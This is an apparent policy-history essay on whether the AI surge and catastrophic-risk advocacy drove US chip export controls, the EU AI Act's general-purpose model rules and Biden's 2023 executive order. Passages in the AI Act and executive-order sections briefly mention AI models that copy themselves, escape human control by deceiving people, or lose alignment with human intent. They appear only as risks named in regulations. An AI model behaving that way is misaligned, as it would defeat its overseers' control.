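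One drafter's account suggests that the stated reasons for the controls were incomplete. Several former officials told The Wire China that Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology at Biden's National Security Council, was a key architect of the policy. In ChinaTalk's 2025 interview *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he said that progress in language models had been "a big focus" in 2022. He said that nuclear modelling and weapons design were the easiest reasons for people to understand, but that they used too few chips for the controls to affect them much.

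Chhabra had by then joined Anthropic, which campaigns for chip controls, and the importance of language models was widely recognized, so he had reasons to make the policy look farsighted. But he was also admitting that the public justification had left out something important, which a former official has little reason to invent. If he was right, the technical progress that later amazed the public had already impressed a few specialists in government, and AI progress was a cause of both the controls and the surge. In the interview, however, he worried about China's use of powerful AI and did not claim that fear of losing control of it had shaped the rule.

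### Where the controls came from

The United States had tried narrower restrictions first. According to CSIS, the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres in 2015, but the centres kept getting them through shell companies. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which gives the armed forces access to the best commercial technology, made it even harder to block military buyers alone. By 2022, officials had concluded that the only way to keep the chips from the Chinese military was to stop selling them to China.

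President Trump's first administration supplied the legal tools. In 2019 it put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on the Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Suppliers got round this by shipping goods that had never been in the United States. In 2020 the administration responded with the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. This stopped TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, from supplying Huawei freely. The administration also blacklisted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Netherlands to limit sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines.

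Meanwhile, two institutions outside the administration were working out how to use these tools to keep America ahead in AI. One was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created and which recommended export controls on China in its 2021 report. The other was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Its scholars Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan co-authored reports calling for tighter control of chips and chipmaking equipment. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that these were the two most influential institutions on the subject outside government. They were connected through Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, who was also a member of the commission.

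By 2021 Matheny, Buchanan, Chhabra and Khan had joined the Biden administration, as had Chris McGuire, who had led research at the commission. McGuire said that his group had noticed a chokepoint in the supply chain, and he credited the Trump administration with showing that the government had the regulatory tools to cut China off.

Other events help explain the date. Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, say that the coming release of a much better Nvidia chip, the H100, was certainly a key factor in the timing. American officials had discussed equipment controls with the Dutch and Japanese since Biden's inauguration without reaching agreement, so they went ahead alone. In August 2022 China held large military exercises around Taiwan after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island. A former official told The Wire China that steps already well under way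 became more urgent after the exercises, but that the controls were not a response to them.

### Did longtermists drive the policy?

The strongest claim that concern about AI risk produced the controls comes from opponents of the controls. Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) argues that longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, were "key players" in Biden's decision, and that they feared advanced AI in the hands of authoritarian governments could threaten humanity's survival. Its follow-up, *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), says the controls gave every sign of "being carefully directed" by CSET.

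CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding, according to the Washington Examiner. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its funds from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and is a leading funder of work on catastrophic AI risk. After Matheny joined the White House, he hired Buchanan under a law that lets the government borrow staff from universities. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it every month.

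In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz complained that such arrangements let staff shape policy to benefit their organisations' funders. Buchanan replied that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also said he had spent his whole career trying to keep the United States ahead of China in AI.

The money and the jobs are good evidence that CSET's people could influence the rule, but poor evidence of what their donors' concerns added to it. Donors often fund people who already agree with them, as the Washington Examiner concedes. Some of the people involved may also not be longtermists. In a discussion of the Jacobin article on an effective altruism forum, one commenter objected that talking about existential risk did not make Eric Schmidt, who chaired the national security commission, a longtermist.

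A different reply is that rivalry with China was enough by itself to produce the controls. Jacobin acknowledges that many commentators credited ordinary protectionism and hostility to China. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies also restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc, through a body called CoCom, without needing a theory about AI. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares that precedent with the current controls.

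Rivalry with China and longtermism are hard to tell apart as motives for the 2022 rule because both would have led to nearly the same restrictions. Someone who mainly feared that AI would escape human control might have wanted limits on American companies too, and the rule put none on the models they could build, which is evidence against that fear as the main motive. But a longtermist who feared that an authoritarian government would use AI to dominate the world would have wanted the same restrictions as a conventional China hawk. Critics point to similarities between the rule and CSET's papers, but these don't distinguish the two motives either, because Pentagon officials had also been writing about Chinese weapons and surveillance for years.

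Still, rivalry alone doesn't explain why the policy changed so much in 2022. The United States and China were already rivals in 2015, when Washington blocked sales only to particular military centres. Previous administrations had aimed to keep China a few generations behind in sensitive technology. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that this was no longer enough and that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible". The failure of narrower controls, the new legal tools and the H100 also contributed to the change, and so, probably, did the arrival of officials who expected AI to become far more powerful.

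Some tightening was probably coming whoever worked in the White House, but CSET's alumni probably brought it forward and made it broader. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a ban on selling advanced AI chips to China had a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2022 with the alumni in office, and 20% without them. By the end of 2026, the chances might be 90% and 70%. If the ban had arrived by the earlier date, the probability that the alumni were necessary would be 67%; for the later date, it would be 22%. Even the higher figure would measure the effect of the alumni, not of longtermism, because most of them might have wanted the same controls for ordinary national security reasons.

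### The October 2023 update

The government tightened the controls a year after the first rule, when the surge was near its height, so the surge could have played a part this time. But a revision was likely anyway, because the bureau had already asked in the 2022 rule whether it should control a broader range of chips. Comments were due by 12 December, less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release.

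The most important change closed a loophole in the first rule, which covered only chips that were both powerful and quick to exchange data. Nvidia had designed versions for China that exchanged data more slowly, the A800 and H800. In its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped considering communication speed and controlled any chip with a "total processing performance" score of 4,800 or more. A buyer could still have replaced one such chip with three that scored 1,600 each, so the bureau also controlled data-centre chips with scores as low as 1,600 if their scores were high enough relative to their area.

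This change is easy to explain without the surge, since officials would have wanted to close such an obvious loophole anyway. But they disagreed about how far to go. According to The Wire China, the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, but the White House and three other agencies refused. Amazement at GPT-4 could have helped the stricter side win by making the chips look more valuable, though nobody has produced a document or witness showing that it did.

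The surge is more visible in the rule's vocabulary. The bureau wrote about supercomputers and "AI applications" in 2022, and about "frontier" models and "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern" in 2023. The newer language closely resembled that of the executive order Biden signed two weeks after the rule's release. The bureau still described mostly military harms, including better weapons, faster battlefield decisions and cyberattacks.

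The bureau also asked the public about two ideas that went beyond the sale of chips:

- Cloud companies might have to identify customers who were training models above some threshold of size, data or computation.
- Manufacturers might build chips that could not work together in the large numbers needed to train the biggest models. In the bureau's example, a group of up to 256 AI chips could exchange data freely among themselves but only very slowly with anything outside the group.

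Both ideas focus on the size of the model, which is what many people worried about catastrophic risk wanted governments to watch. But the bureau only asked for comments, and according to Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023), the rule put no restrictions on cloud providers. CSET's response to the question about cloud computing described the concern as Chinese organisations training models abroad that could help modernise China's military. So rivalry with China is a good explanation for even this part of the rule. The surge probably affected what officials asked about in 2023 more than what they banned.

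### The January 2025 diffusion rule

The strongest case for a lasting effect of the surge on chip policy is a rule that the Biden administration published on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The government had previously controlled hardware, and the new framework also covered the weights of the most advanced AI models (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025).

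The chip part divided the world into three groups. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) lists eighteen allies, among them Britain, Japan and Taiwan, that would keep almost unrestricted access. China and other countries under American arms embargoes would still get no chips. Most countries were in the third group and could buy chips up to a quota, or more if data centres met security conditions. This part is based directly on the rules of 2022 and 2023. Officials feared that Chinese companies were getting chips through other countries and, according to Gibson Dunn, also wanted to stop those companies from renting computing power abroad.

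The part on models required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. The 2023 executive order used the same figure, which is unlikely to be a coincidence because officials could have chosen many other thresholds. The bureau's reasons had also changed since 2022, when it worried about weapons design by the Chinese state. It now warned that AI was giving ordinary people access to tools that once required specialised skills, which could help malicious actors make chemical or biological weapons.

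This is fairly good evidence that the debates of 2023 influenced the control on model weights, but weaker evidence that the control would not have happened without them. Anyone with access to a model's weights can quickly copy them and send them abroad, so a government that wanted to keep the best AI from China would have had a reason to control weights once the models became valuable enough.

The exemptions are also easier to explain by rivalry with China than by fear of catastrophe. The control did not apply to models whose weights anyone could download, or to closed models less powerful than the best of these. A terrorist could therefore have used a powerful open model without breaking the rule. Open models were exempt for a practical reason, since nobody can keep China from getting what is already on the internet, but the exemption meant that the rule did little to prevent the misuse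 that the bureau described.

### Reversals and the bills of 2026

The diffusion rule did not last long enough to have much effect. Companies were due to start complying with its main requirements on 15 May 2025, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule that month. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had argued that America would win the AI race by selling more chips to the rest of the world. He objected to the quotas, but rescinding the rule also removed its control on model weights. The older restrictions on sales to China remained but became negotiable. In August 2025, as The Wire China reports, the administration dropped its own ban on selling China Nvidia's H20 chip, in return for 15% of the revenue. By late 2026 it was also allowing sales of the more powerful H200 case by case.

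Congress, by contrast, moved toward tighter controls. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats pressed Trump over chip controls in September 2026, as he met the Chinese president Xi Jinping. In November, according to IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026), senior members of both parties called for tighter rules after allegations involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. The same day, the committee's chairman agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the three would bar, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell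 line, which is a generation ahead of the H200.

The Huang affair probably sped up these bills without creating them. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) says the bills had been in development for months, and that criticism of Huang and Nvidia persuaded lawmakers to back the package.

Events since 2025 also partly test the claim about longtermists, because the officials who designed the controls had left the White House and the administration had closed the National Security Council directorate where several of them worked. The executive branch then relaxed the controls, which suggests that it mattered who held those jobs. But support in Congress continued after they left, as one would expect if rivalry with China could sustain the policy without those officials.

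Supporters of the new bills also argue mainly about China. Scissors and Wong wrote in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026) that Washington could not claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the Blackwell ban, cited a Ronald Reagan Institute poll in which 64% of Americans said the first priority of chip trade policy should be preventing China from gaining a military advantage in AI, while 24% preferred to let American companies sell their technology abroad (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026).

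## The EU AI Act

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed on 21 April 2021 regulated AI according to how people use it. A company selling software to screen job applicants would have strict duties, while one selling a spam filter would have hardly any. This left a gap for general-purpose AI, which has no particular use until someone applies it to a task. Negotiators filled the gap in several steps, some before ChatGPT's release and some after, so the dated drafts show which rules the surge could have influenced.

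| Text | Duties for general-purpose AI | Could ChatGPT have influenced it? |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | None designed for it | No |
| Slovenian compromise, November 2021 | None, by explicit exemption | No |
| French text, May 2022 | Some high-risk duties, if others might put the system to a high-risk use | No |
| Council position, 6 December 2022 | High-risk duties, which the Commission would adapt later | Almost certainly not, despite the date |
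| Parliament's position, 14 June 2023 | Direct duties for all "foundation models", and more for generative ones | Yes |
| Final deal, 8 December 2023 | Direct duties for all general-purpose models, and more for those with "systemic risk" | Yes |

Two of the drafts are named after countries because member states take turns chairing the Council of the EU, six months at a time, and whichever country is chairing drafts the compromise texts.

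### The drafts before ChatGPT

Slovenia's draft, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), made the gap explicit. It added an article under which selling or using a general-purpose system would trigger none of the Act's requirements. The Act's duties depended on a system's "intended purpose", and Slovenia's text treated general-purpose systems as having no such purpose.

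Six months later, the French text of 13 May deleted the exemption, according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), a think tank note. Providers of general-purpose systems would have duties if others might use their systems for high-risk purposes, and would have to help companies that built on those systems to comply. The text gave image and speech recognition as examples, so its drafters were probably not thinking mainly of chatbots.

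The French draft included general-purpose AI more than six months before ChatGPT's release, so the surge did not cause its inclusion. Weiss-Blatt claims that Max Tegmark got the EU to include it, and his Future of Life Institute may have helped. Risto Uuk, the institute's head of European policy, writes in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026) that the institute and others warned about the omission of general-purpose AI in a public consultation in August 2021. The drafts don't show whose warning, if anyone's, persuaded the French.

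### A position that only looks like a response

Ministers adopted the Council's position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. Some legal scholarship mistakenly describes the position's rules on general-purpose AI as a quick response to the chatbot. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, says in its investigation *Byte by byte* that the Council proposed them "just after the launch of ChatGPT", which is accurate but could lead readers to the same mistake.

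ChatGPT's release could not have prompted the general-purpose AI provisions in the Council of the EU's version of the AI Act, because they were written before it. According to the Council's November 2022 version of the proposal, Czech officials prepared a second compromise after a debate in July, discussed a third in September and a fourth in October and November, and then wrote the final text. On 18 November, twelve days before ChatGPT's release, the member states' ambassadors unanimously agreed to send that text to ministers "without any changes". Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act* adds that the provisions on general-purpose AI had not changed since late September.

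ChatGPT could at most have made ministers keener to approve a text that their ambassadors had already accepted. The position passes the hoop test because the final decision came after ChatGPT's release, but ChatGPT did not affect its content. A clause can be written long before the vote on it, so the date of the vote shows only the latest it could have been written.

The Council's rules were also weak. A general-purpose system that people might use for high-risk purposes would have to meet the high-risk requirements, but only after the Commission had adapted them in separate legal acts. The Commission would have up to 18 months after the law took effect to do this. Providers could avoid the duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in their instructions, as long as they did so in good faith and had no good reason to expect misuse. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the postponement to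 intense lobbying by large technology companies, which wanted the duties to fall on the businesses using their models. OpenAI had made a similar argument to the EU shortly before it released ChatGPT.

### What changed in Parliament

The European Parliament had been debating general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022, so it would probably have adopted some rules on it anyway. ChatGPT made the debate much more heated. By March 2023 the two members leading the work, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, had proposed to treat systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a centre-right member, objected that this would make many harmless activities high-risk. The pause letter came out only in late March, so it probably had little effect on this proposal.

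Parliament's final position, in June, was less sweeping. It no longer treated such systems as high-risk by default and instead created a category of foundation models, a term from a Stanford University paper that predates ChatGPT. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's summary, the new Article 28b would require providers to deal with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Providers of generative models would also have to disclose that AI had produced the content and summarise the copyrighted material they had trained on. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) calls Parliament's position the first draft to take full account of developments in general-purpose AI.

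The duties on disclosure and copyright suggest that amazement at ChatGPT mattered more than warnings about extinction. The summary of Article 28b does not mention loss of human control, though a broad duty to address safety risks could cover it.

Uuk also thinks ChatGPT was decisive. He writes that the gap was already known, but that ChatGPT "made it politically impossible to ignore". He is not neutral, since he helped to shape these rules and his employer, the Future of Life Institute, lobbied on them. It suits him to say that the institute saw the problem first. But he credits the change in 2023 to ChatGPT rather than to the institute's own pause letter, which makes his account more believable.

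His phrase is still a little too strong. The member states had unanimously agreed on duties before ChatGPT came out, so they hadn't ignored the gap. But they had postponed the difficult decisions, and ChatGPT made the delay much harder to defend. Parliament wrote its requirements directly into the law, whereas the Council had left the requirements to the Commission. If 2023 was a policy window, Parliament was well placed to use it, because a debate was already under way and outside groups had been asking for such rules since 2021.

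### What the lobbying records show

Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 meetings on AI that members of Parliament registered between January and mid-October 2023. Of these, 225 took place before the June vote. Two thirds were with companies and trade associations, up from 56% in 2019–22, and about a tenth were with civil society groups. The busiest month was March, with 67 meetings, including seven with the American Chamber of Commerce and four each with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI that year, 84 of them with industry and one with academics.

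March was also when members proposed the strict rules on general-purpose AI. The timing is good evidence that the companies took the proposal seriously, but weaker evidence that they defeated it. Corporate Europe Observatory thinks the lobbying worked, because Parliament retreated in the following months. But Voss and other members on the right also opposed the proposal, which would have needed a majority even without any lobbying.

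Ronit Justo-Hanani's *The Politics of Artificial Intelligence Regulation and Governance Reform in the European Union* (2022), one of the two process-tracing studies of EU policy, followed the EU's digital reforms from 2017 onwards. According to a summary in Wang (2025), *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, it attributed the reforms to competing economic interests, the EU's institutional structure and preferences within Europe. Justo-Hanani's study appeared before ChatGPT, so it can't measure the surge's effect, but it suggests that the EU had enough reasons to regulate AI without the surge.

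Wang's undergraduate thesis at Peking University uses drafts, company position papers, lobbying records and press reports to trace the rules on general-purpose AI from June 2022 to December 2023. Wang finds that lawmakers made limited compromises until December 2022, became stricter until June 2023 despite lobbying by American companies, and then made large concessions.

This seems to contradict Corporate Europe Observatory's view that lawmakers were already giving way before June, because the two claims rely on different baselines. Parliament's June text was weaker than its leading members' proposal in March but stricter than the Council's position of the previous December. The Council's position is the better baseline for judging the surge's effect, because the March proposal was itself a product of the surge.

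### The boom creates opponents

Enthusiasm for AI also produced opposition to regulating it. Mistral AI, a French company, started in spring 2023 and raised 105 million euros within four weeks. Aleph Alpha, a German company that existed before ChatGPT, raised about 500 million dollars later that year. Governments that had few model companies to protect in 2022 now had, or hoped they had, national champions.

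Cédric O, a former French digital minister and by then an adviser to Mistral, wrote that Parliament's rules would effectively ban European language models. He also helped start an open letter, signed by 150 European companies, warning that heavy regulation would make Europe less productive than the United States. The German economy minister, Robert Habeck, told diplomats and industry representatives that Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe.

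In October 2023 Spain, which then chaired the Council, proposed stricter rules for the most powerful models. Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* reported in November that France, Germany and several other countries opposed this. France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead of binding rules for models. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that their resistance made Parliament's negotiators walk out of one meeting. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act*, the dispute threatened the whole Act, and France and Germany feared that their companies would be at a competitive disadvantage.

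Both countries had accepted duties for general-purpose AI a year earlier, and France had drafted the first ones. In November 2022, Germany's representative stated that the country supported the Council's text but wanted some improvements, according to the Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2022). The obvious explanation for the reversal is that both countries now had promising companies, but the two governments may also have changed their minds less than it appears. The Council's position had left the details for later and given member states the final say over them, while the 2023 proposals would bind model developers directly. France had also written its 2022 draft as chair of the Council, a role in which a country is supposed to find compromises rather than pursue its own interests.

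Wang argues that European start-ups succeeded where the American giants had failed because they had exclusive access to their own governments, gave more credible information and shared the EU's wish for technological independence. This is plausible, but Wang overstates how much the start-ups won by describing the final rules as little more than encouragement to self-regulate for all but a few models. Every provider of a general-purpose model has binding duties on copyright and training data, and most must also document their models. Agence Europe judged when negotiators reached their deal that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed" over the three governments' codes of conduct.

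The three governments did get some concessions. Until the EU has formal technical standards, model providers can show that they meet their duties by following a code of practice. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the models pose systemic risk, which is useful to a company like Mistral that gives some models away.

### Where the systemic-risk tier came from

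The final law puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the models from theft and attack, and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces this tier to proposals by the Commission and the Spanish presidency. According to that analysis, the proposals combined the substance of Parliament's text and the structure of the Council's with elements of the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, two recent EU laws on online platforms.

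Negotiators took much of the tier's legal form from the Digital Markets Act, which the EU adopted in 2022 and which had nothing to do with ChatGPT or the risk of human extinction. That law covers platforms with a "significant impact on the internal market" and uses 10,000 business users in the EU as one of its tests. The Council of the EU's version of the AI Act proposal from 28 November 2023 contained the same phrase and number for AI models. Both laws also let a company above the threshold argue that, "exceptionally", it should not be in the stricter category.

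The threshold for computing power is more recent. The draft of 28 November presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^26 operations. Biden had put the same figure in his executive order four weeks earlier, so the negotiators probably copied it or relied on the same advice. By 6 December, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) had lowered the threshold tenfold, to 10^25, and dropped the number of users as a main test, though the final law keeps that number in an annex of criteria that the Commission may consider.

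Neither draft gives a reason for the lower threshold, but a threshold of 10^26 would have covered no existing model. Negotiators probably wanted the tier to apply to something from the start. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023), writing the day after the deal, thought that 10^25 covered GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini, and perhaps one or two others, but he still considered it too high.

There were reasons to want such a tier besides fear of powerful models. In a paper of 13 October 2023, which Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, Microsoft argued that the Act should cover only the most capable models. A company that wanted less regulation could support a high threshold because it would exempt all other models. A high threshold also suited the French and German governments, since neither of the models Hacker named was European. Google, however, wanted negotiators to reject the tier.

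The strongest sign of catastrophic-risk advocacy is the negotiators' list of risks. The draft of 6 December 2023 explains systemic risk partly by referring to what unnamed "international approaches" had identified. Its list includes chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The last phrase comes from the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November, and much of the rest of the list closely follows a code of conduct that the G7 countries had published two days earlier. The negotiators must have worked from these texts or from something copied from them.

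By October 2023, negotiators were discussing special rules for models that "may not yet be fully understood". Less than five years earlier, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger had proposed red lines for artificial general intelligence, and for AI that people can no longer understand or control, while on a Commission expert group, but his colleagues did not take him seriously.

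The list is in a recital, which creates no duties of its own but explains to companies and officials what the binding duty to assess systemic risk is about. Even without the warnings, the EU might well have put extra duties on developers of the largest models, since it had just done the same for the largest platforms. But those duties would probably have concerned bias, disinformation and market power much more than models that copy themselves.

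### How much the surge changed

The EU would almost certainly have adopted an AI law without the surge. All the member states had agreed on a full text before ChatGPT's release, and Parliament was already preparing its own. If anything, the surge put the law at risk, because the November 2023 dispute over how to regulate AI models nearly prevented its adoption.

There is little sign that the surge brought the deal forward. In November 2022, Parliament's committees expected to vote in the first quarter of 2023. They voted on 11 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act*. The new argument about ChatGPT may have caused the delay, but so may other disputes. According to the Council of the EU's October 2023 note on the proposal, negotiators also failed in early October to agree on which systems should count as high-risk, a question that dates from the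 2021 proposal. The final talks lasted about 36 hours, and the first 22 covered general-purpose AI among other subjects. Public attention may have made negotiators more determined to finish, but so did the European elections of June 2024, which would have happened without ChatGPT.

The draft AI Act already covered general-purpose AI before the 2023 surge of attention, but the final rules for it probably would not have been written without the surge. Before ChatGPT, no Council draft had put duties on model providers regardless of how a model was used, required a summary of training data, or set a compute threshold. ChatGPT was probably the main cause of the duties that apply to all general-purpose models. The warnings about AI risk had a more visible effect on the extra rules for models with systemic risk, especially the list of dangers, but those rules would have been much less likely if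 ChatGPT had not made powerful models a political issue.

The Commission had already proposed maximum fines of 6% of worldwide turnover in 2021, so the surge can explain at most one percentage point of the final 7%. It had a much larger effect on model developers. The Council's position would have let them avoid most duties by ruling out high-risk uses. The final law removed that option and lets the Commission fine them up to 3% of turnover. Their duties would probably have been stricter if the same boom had not given France and Germany AI companies to protect.

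### The rules in 2026

Since then, the older part of the Act has been delayed more than the part that the surge produced. The amending regulation of July 2026 delayed most of the high-risk duties, which date from the 2021 proposal, by sixteen months. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, as the original law provided, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

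The revision also affected some of the surge-era rules. During the negotiations, the Council of the EU (2026) discussed a six-month transitional period for providers that had to add machine-readable marks to the output of existing generative systems. It also discussed how the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose models, should share supervision with national authorities when one company makes both a model and a system based on it.

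The model rules may have lasted partly because they apply to few companies, many of which have accepted them. Uuk reports that more than twenty companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the code of practice that experts completed in July 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The high-risk rules affect employers, banks, schools and public authorities across Europe, so many more organisations had a reason to want them delayed.

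The AI Office had more than 125 staff by July 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models and require a company to reduce a model's risks or withdraw the model. One of its units works on dangers such as large-scale cyberattacks and chemical or biological threats, which are close to what advocates warned about in 2023. Uuk cautions that how well the rules work will depend on whether officials are willing to make difficult decisions.

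The separate regime for models may itself have protected these rules. Under the Council's 2022 position, general-purpose AI would have been subject to a version of the high-risk requirements, so delaying those requirements would probably have delayed its rules too. If so, the surge affected the rules' survival as well as their content. But this argument depends on several steps, and one is especially doubtful, because without the AI boom and the accompanying worries about competitiveness, European governments might have felt less need to revise the Act in 2026.

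## The US executive order of October 2023

The EU's dated drafts show which parts of the AI Act came before ChatGPT. The Biden White House published only the finished executive order, so judging how the surge affected it requires comparing its clauses with older documents and weighing what officials said afterwards. Some clauses repeat policies from before ChatGPT, but the best-known clause, which requires developers to report very large training runs, had no counterpart in any earlier order on AI.

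### Where the clauses came from

The table sorts the main clauses of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) by their clearest older source.

| Subject | Older source | What Biden added |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights | Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (October 2022), racial equity order (February 2023) | Tasks and deadlines for particular agencies |
| Federal agencies' own use of AI | Trump's order on federal AI (December 2020), the Blueprint | Chief AI officers and a council to coordinate them |
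| Standards | NIST's risk framework (January 2023) | Guides for generative AI and for testing the most powerful models |
| Checks on cloud customers | Order 13984 (January 2021) | Reports on foreign customers who train large models |
| Gene-synthesis screening | Government guidance to DNA suppliers (2010) | A condition on federal research money |
| Labels for AI-generated content | Companies' voluntary commitments (July 2023) | Official reports and guidance |
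| Safety-test results | Companies' voluntary commitments (July 2023) | A legal duty to share them with the government |
| Training runs and computing clusters | None | A legal duty to report the largest |

In his letter to the Speaker of the House, Biden traced the cloud clauses to a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama declared in April 2015. Trump added to it on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, when he issued Order 13984 and told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies check who their foreign customers were. Biden extended these checks to foreign firms that resell American cloud services. He also wanted cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that might help with cyberattacks, which Trump's order had not mentioned.

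The idea of gene-synthesis screening was more than a decade old by 2023, though the surge may explain why it was included in an AI order that year. Laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from commercial suppliers, and screening means checking that the sequence is not from a dangerous pathogen and that the customer has a good reason to want it. The health department had been asking suppliers to screen orders voluntarily since 2010. Biden told his science office to write a screening framework that drew on "existing United States Government guidance". He also added a financial incentive for suppliers to screen, since scientists with federal grants would have to buy from those that did.

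The reporting duties are the newest part of the order. Biden based them on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets a president give orders to private companies for national defence. Developers of the most powerful models had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the training and the weights, and how the models had performed in safety tests. Until NIST wrote guidance on testing, companies had to hand over results only if they had tested for certain dangers, including help with biological weapons, the discovery of software flaws, and a model's ability to copy itself.

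Initially, the duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters had to report any that could do 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in a little under twelve days.

The order's definition of a dangerous model also covered models that could escape human control by deceiving people. Clauses about loss of control and self-copying are signs of catastrophic-risk advocacy. They did not come from the Blueprint, whose five principles concern unsafe or ineffective systems, discrimination, privacy, explanations and access to a human alternative.

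### Buchanan's case for continuity

Ben Buchanan, who had helped to design the chip controls, became the White House's special adviser on AI. In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), an interview six weeks before Biden left office, he presented the order as a continuation of earlier work. He said of the Blueprint that "we were thinking about this before ChatGPT", and that the order made much of the Blueprint's vision more concrete. The interviewer, Gregory Allen, mentioned a panellist's view that the Blueprint and the order might have come from a different administration than the 2024 national security memorandum on AI. Buchanan replied that the same people had written all three.

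His account fits the first few rows of the table well, but not the reporting duties. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Blueprint, dismissed the effective altruists' focus on cataclysmic AI risk as "speculative science fiction" in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which Politico published in October 2023, before the order came out. He was talking about advocacy in Washington, not the order, but it is hard to see clauses about models that deceive their operators as a more concrete version of the Blueprint.

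Those clauses may derive more from the chip controls. Buchanan told Allen that he was convinced of the importance of computing power before he joined the government, and the October 2022 controls already regulated AI through computing power. If the same officials used that approach again in 2023, the compute threshold's origins predate ChatGPT too, though they lie in trade policy rather than civil rights.

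Buchanan also had a reason to stress continuity. Trump had promised to repeal the order, and Buchanan was arguing that its ideas were not partisan. He described the administration's approach as a light touch with no AI regulation, which understates the order's compulsory reporting duty.

### How the White House hurried

It is uncertain when the drafting began. Wake Up To Politics' *How Washington is taking on AI* (2023), a newsletter from the week of the signing, relays a report that Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, began crafting an order after Congress's latest technology bill collapsed in 2022. If he started that summer or autumn, the order was under way before ChatGPT's release. But the bill may have collapsed only when that Congress ended in early January 2023, and by then ChatGPT was already famous. A dated outline would be better evidence of the order's origin than anything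 now known.

There is much better evidence that ChatGPT made officials hurry. In March 2023 Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, brought a laptop into the Oval Office to show the president what AI could do. According to WIRED's *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (2024), the demonstration and the order that followed happened because "ChatGPT had stunned the world". In a mid-2023 CNN report carried by the Oregon station KTVZ, officials said they were urgently preparing executive orders for that summer. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, said that AI policy had to "measure time in weeks".

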